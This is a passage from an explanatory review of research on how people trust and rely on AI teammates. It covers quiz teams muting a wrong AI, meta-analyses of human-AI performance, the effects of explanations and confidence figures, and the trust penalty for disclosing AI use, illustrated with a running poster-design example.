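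Personal taste may be another exception. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends rather than software to recommend books, films and jokes, and consider this reasonable. Their own dating task was about a stranger's taste, so participants had no preference of their own to defend.

Han and colleagues interviewed stage designers who met almost every condition under which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm's. The designers had seen Midjourney fail, the human judgement was partly their own, and they were choosing images by taste. An experiment on how people take advice about song rankings from an unfamiliar algorithm would have been a poor guide to the designers' behaviour.

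### Muting an AI teammate

Unlike someone making a single bet on a forecaster, teammates keep revising how much they rely on each other. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in live quiz tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, drafted their AI teammates from 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On some questions, any player, including the AI, could buzz in and answer alone. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, but they had to decide before knowing what it would answer. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted it. Teams also muted up to 30% more on topics that were difficult for AIs, such as music. In one game, an AI buzzed in and wrongly answered Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence,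 to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ. The AI's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, which together gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned. In hindsight, 73% of mutes came too late, after the AI may have lost points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average. The paper also states that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, which is hard to reconcile with so many late ones. Teams were usually a little slow to give up on a poor AI, but occasionally gave up on a useful one after a few early mistakes.

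Other questions tested whether teams took advice. The humans agreed on an initial answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, including any they had muted, before giving a final answer. A team could therefore distrust an AI's buzzer timing and still use its answers. The humans' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7% for the final answers.

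Gor and colleagues found that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they needed one, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7%. These rates are low, but the players were experts who had to commit to an answer first and got plenty of feedback. Teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Being good at quizzes did not make a team good at using AI, as one of the strongest teams relied on it too little and one of the weakest too much.

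Players couldn't mute human teammates, so the study can't show whether players would have been more patient with a human who had answered "Willy Wonka".

### An unreliable AI called Pixie

An AI's manner can interfere with what people learn from its mistakes. In *Human or machine?*, a University of Glasgow thesis, Bailey (2025) asked 44 people to work out where street photographs had been taken, with advice from two scripted teammates, a human and an AI. The AI was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and its style was either plain and technical or warm and enthusiastic, with the name Pixie. Participants saw the correct location after every photograph. They rated which teammate had influenced them on a scale from 0 (only the human) to 100 (only the AI).

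| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 76.8 | 61.5 |
| Pixie | 68.8 | 65.2 |

The plain AI had much less influence when it was unreliable. The influence of Pixie, the human-like AI, hardly changed, and the small drop could easily be chance. Bailey concludes that people trusted the human-like AI more when reliability was low, but the direct comparison (65.2 against 61.5) was not significant. There is better support for the finding that people responded less to Pixie's reliability than to the plain AI's, though with only 11 people in each group, this also needs a larger test.

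People did not necessarily rely too much on the unreliable Pixie, either. Whether an AI should have less influence after a mistake depends on who would get that influence instead, and the human teammate was right only 30% of the time. An AI that was right 60% of the time was still a much better adviser. People with the unreliable Pixie got 54% of the locations right, compared with 46% for those with the unreliable plain AI, though this gap may also be due to chance.

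### Does it pay to involve people?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

The average combines two different situations. Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. When the task in the same experiment was to spot fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when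 to overrule the AI. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

On creative tasks, such as producing text or an image, people and AI together did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.27 worse on decisions. The difference between task types was significant. But the creative result came from only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so it does not establish that people and AI create better things together than either does alone.

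The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code the studies, and by late October had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Much as in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so combinations have not clearly become worse.

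The results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but dividing the work this way suits creative tasks, where Ines could choose the idea and leave the AI to produce the versions. Working alone, the AI was clearly better than people at decisions, but the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. That may no longer be true, because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

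There is some evidence that conversation helps. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right. Chatting with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to more than the 71% GPT-4o got alone. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right alone but still raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they can't have simply copied its answers.

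Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's advice without being able to discuss it. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation is a plausible reason for the contrast between the two datasets, since someone who can ask follow-up questions has a chance to find the flaw in an answer. But the datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems, so it may not be the only reason.

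People also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had not been designed to help participants learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people the outcome of their decisions, though the researchers call this result tentative. Ines gets this feedback when she can compare an image with what she wanted, but not for details she can't judge, such as whether the rigging on a fishing boat is correct.

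All these averages measure performance, such as accuracy, speed or rated quality, not whether a picture matches what Ines and Karl had in mind.

### When a second person catches the mistake

A second person is useful if they notice mistakes the first one misses. If Ines and Karl each overlook 30% of the mistakes in the AI's images, and their oversights are unrelated, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both of them. If they overlook exactly the same mistakes, 30% still get past both, and the second check only makes them more confident.

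Averaging two people's estimates works best when their mistakes point in different directions. If the festival needs 52 posters, and Ines guesses 40 and Karl guesses 60, their average of 50 is closer than either guess. If they guess 40 and 44, their average of 42 is worse than Karl's guess alone. According to research that Logg and colleagues cite, someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own guess, but people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice.

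Partners with a lot in common are more likely to share a mistake. Two people with the same first language can miss the same ambiguity in an English prompt. If Ines and Karl both learned what the lighthouse looks like from the same postcard, neither will know that the town has since repainted the lighthouse. An hour of planning together can also make them overlook the same problems, since each has heard the other explain what the picture is supposed to show.

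The quiz tournaments show that a shared mistake can be persuasive. When the humans and one of their two AIs gave the same wrong answer, the humans failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. A human colleague who agrees with a wrong answer could well have the same effect.

The AIs helped mostly because their knowledge differed from the players'. Up to three experts discussed each question before seeing the AIs' answers, and they were still wrong more often than right. But the organisers wrote questions to expose different weaknesses in humans and AIs, so an AI may add less to an ordinary team.

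The best partner to ask can also change from one detail to the next. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), Ma, Lei and colleagues had 293 people predict, with advice from an AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right about each case, and steered people towards whichever was more likely to be right. This led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. If an AI has a 60% chance of being right about the lighthouse and Ines has a 50% chance, she should listen to the AI. But if Karl grew up next to the lighthouse, she should listen to him instead.

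Ines might therefore find more mistakes of fact by consulting the festival's brief, a recent photograph or an AI than by asking a colleague who knows only what she knows. But she needs Karl to check whether the picture matches what the pair intended, because half of the intention is his. His check will be more independent if he says what he sees in the picture before she tells him what she thinks of it. The quiz teams took a similar precaution by settling on an answer before they saw the AIs' suggestions.

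Whether an image is worth a second check depends partly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the print run costs €400, there is a 5% chance that Ines has missed a wrong date, and Karl would catch half of such mistakes. His check saves €10 on average (400 × 0.05 × 0.5), which is well worth a minute of his time. Checking the date on a rough draft saves almost nothing, because they can replace the image in seconds.

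## Transparency, explanations and disclosure

"Transparency" can mean explaining how an output came about, reporting how confident the system is, or disclosing to other people that AI was involved. Suppose the AI teammate recommends the dawn scene to Ines because the brief asks for a striped lighthouse and the night scene shows a plain one. This explanation helps her check the picture faster because she knows where to look. The AI also gives 60% confidence that the stripes are the right colour. Ines later discloses to the festival committee that an AI made the picture.

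An explanation gives Ines a claim she can check. If the tower has no stripes, she should trust the recommendation less. A confidence figure gives no reasons, but it can direct her to the weakest details, provided it is accurate. About 80 of every 100 details that the AI is 80% sure about should be right. The quiz AI was 90% confident in its wrong answer, "Willy Wonka", so its teammates would have done better without the number.

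Disclosure mostly affects what the committee thinks of Ines. It might prompt them to check the rigging on the boats, but it doesn't show whether the rigging is wrong.

Creative partners often want reasons more than numbers. Karl can give reasons, but Midjourney gave the stage designers none. Some writers interviewed by Gero and colleagues wanted to know what criteria a program used to assess writing. The meaning of a complaint that a scene is slow depends on whether the reader cares about plot or atmosphere.

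### Do explanations raise trust?

People tend to trust AI slightly more when it is more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024 in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between an AI's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. If the studies had all compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, this correlation would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

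The results varied widely between studies. The published estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly fall between about 0.01 and 0.38. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who already like a system find its explanations clearer. Most of the evidence concerns older AI, such as decision trees and classification networks, and Atf and Lewis did not set out to cover generative systems.

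Higher average trust isn't necessarily better. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". If half of AI systems were good and half were poor, ideal explanations would raise trust in the good ones and lower it in the poor ones. The average effect on trust could then be zero, even though everyone was making better decisions.

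There is some evidence that explanations raise trust when they shouldn't. The clearer evidence comes from the experiment on explanation styles mentioned earlier, in which people who saw example-based explanations were worse at keeping their own right answer when the AI was wrong. Atf and Lewis also warn about over-reliance, citing an experiment by Ayoub, Yang and Zhou on a model for fighting COVID-19 misinformation, in which explanations increased trust more for false claims than for true ones. But a model of this kind judges whether claims are true, so a "false claim" may be one that the model had correctly rejected, in which case the extra trust was deserved.

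Language models add another difficulty because they can generate a fluent reason for almost anything. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin showing that a model's step-by-step explanation may not give the actual reasons for its answer. If the AI teammate's explanation for choosing dawn is the lighthouse, Ines can check the lighthouse, but she can't tell whether it affected the choice. Karl may not fully know his own reasons either, but Ines can compare his explanation with what she has learned about his taste over the years.

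People sometimes care less about how a system works than about who built it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it barely changed their experience of the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. In Lee and See's terms, they were judging the system's purpose more than its process.

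*The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* (2025), a review of 37 papers, concludes that explanations help people and AI teammates build a shared understanding, but that people may not need an explanation when they already agree with the AI. The two works it cites for this date from 2000 and 2012, well before the chatbots now used in creative work. Leaving out the explanation is also risky when the person and the AI are both wrong, since an explanation might have exposed the mistake.

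### Adding how sure the AI is

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) tested explanations and confidence figures together. They asked 112 people in the United States to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. The researchers then varied how much help participants received from a model that was right 75% of the time, compared with about 66% for people working alone in a pilot test.

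The 56 cases fell into four equal groups, one for each combination of high or low model confidence and typically high or low human confidence. This made it possible to separate the effect of the model's confidence from that of people's self-confidence. Both affected trust and reliance.

In Papantonis and Belle's study, confidence figures were enough to improve accuracy. Explanations improved people's understanding of the model, in both self-reports and tests. Earlier experiments they review also found that confidence figures improved decisions at least as much as explanations did, and that adding explanations to the figures did not improve accuracy further.

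Those experiments may undervalue explanations for creative work. Someone guessing a stranger's salary only needs to know whether to accept the answer before moving on to the next stranger, whereas Ines will write another prompt. If she learns that the generator drew yachts because it interpreted "harbour" as a marina, she can change the word. A 55% confidence score for the boats would only indicate that something might be wrong.

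An AI's confidence also means little on a matter of taste, such as whether dawn is lovelier than night. The AI could still estimate how likely Ines is to prefer dawn, as Hahn and colleagues' belief graph estimates what a user wants in a picture. That estimate would describe the AI's uncertainty about her, and she could correct it.

Admitting doubt can affect different parts of trust in opposite ways. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Malle and Ullman that separates performance trust (whether a partner is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). Wood argues that the same change to a system can lower one kind of trust and raise the other. An AI that admits it is only 55% sure may seem less capable but more sincere, and a single trust score could hide both changes.

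Newer systems often express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on course advisers, cite recent studies in which the way an AI marked the factual reliability of its answers affected trust, and expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on it. Whether such phrases help depends, as with percentages, on whether the system uses them when it is more likely to be wrong.

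### When an AI corrects a human adviser

AI can also make a person's mistakes more visible. In the course-planning simulation, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six versions of a scripted session. In half of them, the human adviser at first missed an invalid course. In versions without AI, the adviser later found the problem in a rule book. In the others, the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, or the AI checked it automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

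Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the same adviser again.

| Who found the problem | Adviser made no mistake | Adviser missed the problem at first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, using a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Mistakes clearly damaged trust in the adviser, even though someone always corrected them. Trust appeared to fall less when an AI was involved, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only 22 to 29 people. A further analysis favoured the view that it made no difference whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in by itself. That analysis left out the groups without an AI, so it can't show whether having an AI protects an adviser's reputation.

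Ratings of the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. Trust in the adviser and AI as a pair fell somewhat after a mistake. The drop was significant on two of the three statements and just short of significance on the third. The mistake accounted for 3% to 6% of the variation in ratings of the pair, compared with 8% to 11% of the variation in ratings of the adviser in the same sessions.

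Kim and colleagues suggest that people held the human responsible because the human was the one advising them. The AI also gave them little to judge, since it flagged the invalid course without showing how sure it was or how it reached that conclusion. An AI that explained the rule might have earned more trust, but nobody tested that version.

If the same thing happens with the poster, an AI that spots the wrong date in Karl's draft could lower Ines's trust in Karl without raising her trust in the AI. The comparison is loose, because the participants clicked through one session with an adviser they had never met, while Ines has seen Karl get hundreds of dates right.

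### Admitting to AI help

Disclosing AI use has a more consistent effect on trust in a person, and the effect is usually negative. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

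(Percentages like these depend on the rating scale. A fall from 5 to 4 is 20%, but if the same scale started at 0 instead of 1, it would be a fall from 4 to 3, or 25%.)

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not the audience already knew about the AI. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

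Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to lost legitimacy, meaning that using AI seems to break accepted rules for how to do a job. They examined this further in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations.

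The sample was so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, though Schilke and Reimann found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment. Dismissing someone by chatbot is also an unusually cold use of AI, and few people would react as strongly to AI help with a poster.

Those who saw the disclosure thought the director's way of working less typical, and thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. The researchers propose that people first notice that something is unusual and then start to doubt the person's effort and sincerity. Their experiment can't confirm that order, because they measured these opinions without changing them one at a time. In a separate set of written interviews, 54 of 130 people had no concerns about a manager who said she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants, so the reaction is far from universal. (ChatGPT also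 did most of the coding of the interviews, which the paper discloses.)

Other researchers have found similar penalties. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that people thought less of messages written by an AI or by a person with AI help. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, who rated the same kind of work lower when they believed an AI had written or helped write it. The average gap was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 6%, according to the magazine article *The authenticity penalty*.

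That is a small effect, and it concerns opinions of the writing, not trust in the writer. Labels can affect the two differently. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Rae in which an AI label left trust in the text unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Labels may affect behaviour even less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports that result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. A committee could think less of Ines for using AI and still find her poster just as appealing.

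### The case for telling people anyway

Disclosing AI use preserves more trust on average than staying silent only if exposure is likely enough. The usual argument for disclosure is that getting caught is worse, and Schilke and Reimann found a larger loss of trust when a third party exposed someone's AI use, for example with an AI detector. Suppose disclosure would lower Ines's trust in Karl by one point and exposure would lower it by two. If the chance of exposure is 30%, silence lowers her trust by 0.6 points on average, less than the one point lost by disclosing. Silence becomes worse only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance may well be that high for two people who share documents every day, and much lower for a stranger selling a story online.

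A better argument is that the audience wants to know. Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Online Storytelling Spaces*, surveyed 157 readers and writers of fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. They found that 86% wanted authors to disclose AI use, and 58% would feel deceived if they found out later. But 66% also said that knowing a story came from an AI would make them less interested in reading it, and some blocked authors who admitted to using AI. These readers want honesty and would punish it. (The researchers had to discard 332 of the original 489 responses because they appeared to come from bots.)

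Omitting a disclosure can also affect trust when people suspect that AI is everywhere, and an honest label can help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI writing when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI texts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises a study of research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues, in which readers speculated about the origin of texts that had no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trustworthiness. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a language model as the clearest.

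Detailed disclosure of AI use can lower trust even when people prefer it. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that people who use AI for everyday tasks generally preferred describing what they had done to using a bare label, because they feared a label would erase their own contribution. In an experiment with news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers also liked detailed disclosures, or at least the option to see the details, but the detailed version lowered their trust scores and a one-line disclosure did not. A short notice with more information on request may be a reasonable compromise for a poster, but a co-author probably deserves the full account.

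A visible prompt, like those in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, is both a disclosure and an explanation, because it shows Ines which ideas Karl supplied and which parts need checking. Seeing the prompt may still lower her opinion of him. Schilke and Reimann studied first impressions of strangers and leave open whether disclosure has the same effect in established relationships.

Nobody knows whether the penalty will fade. If AI use seems suspicious mainly because it is unusual, the suspicion should weaken as more people use it. But in the creative-writing experiments, the penalty held steady while AI improved rapidly, and perceived authenticity helped to explain it. Objections about authenticity can persist even when a practice is familiar. Ghostwriting is old and common, but one of the novelists whom Gero and colleagues interviewed still disapproved of it.
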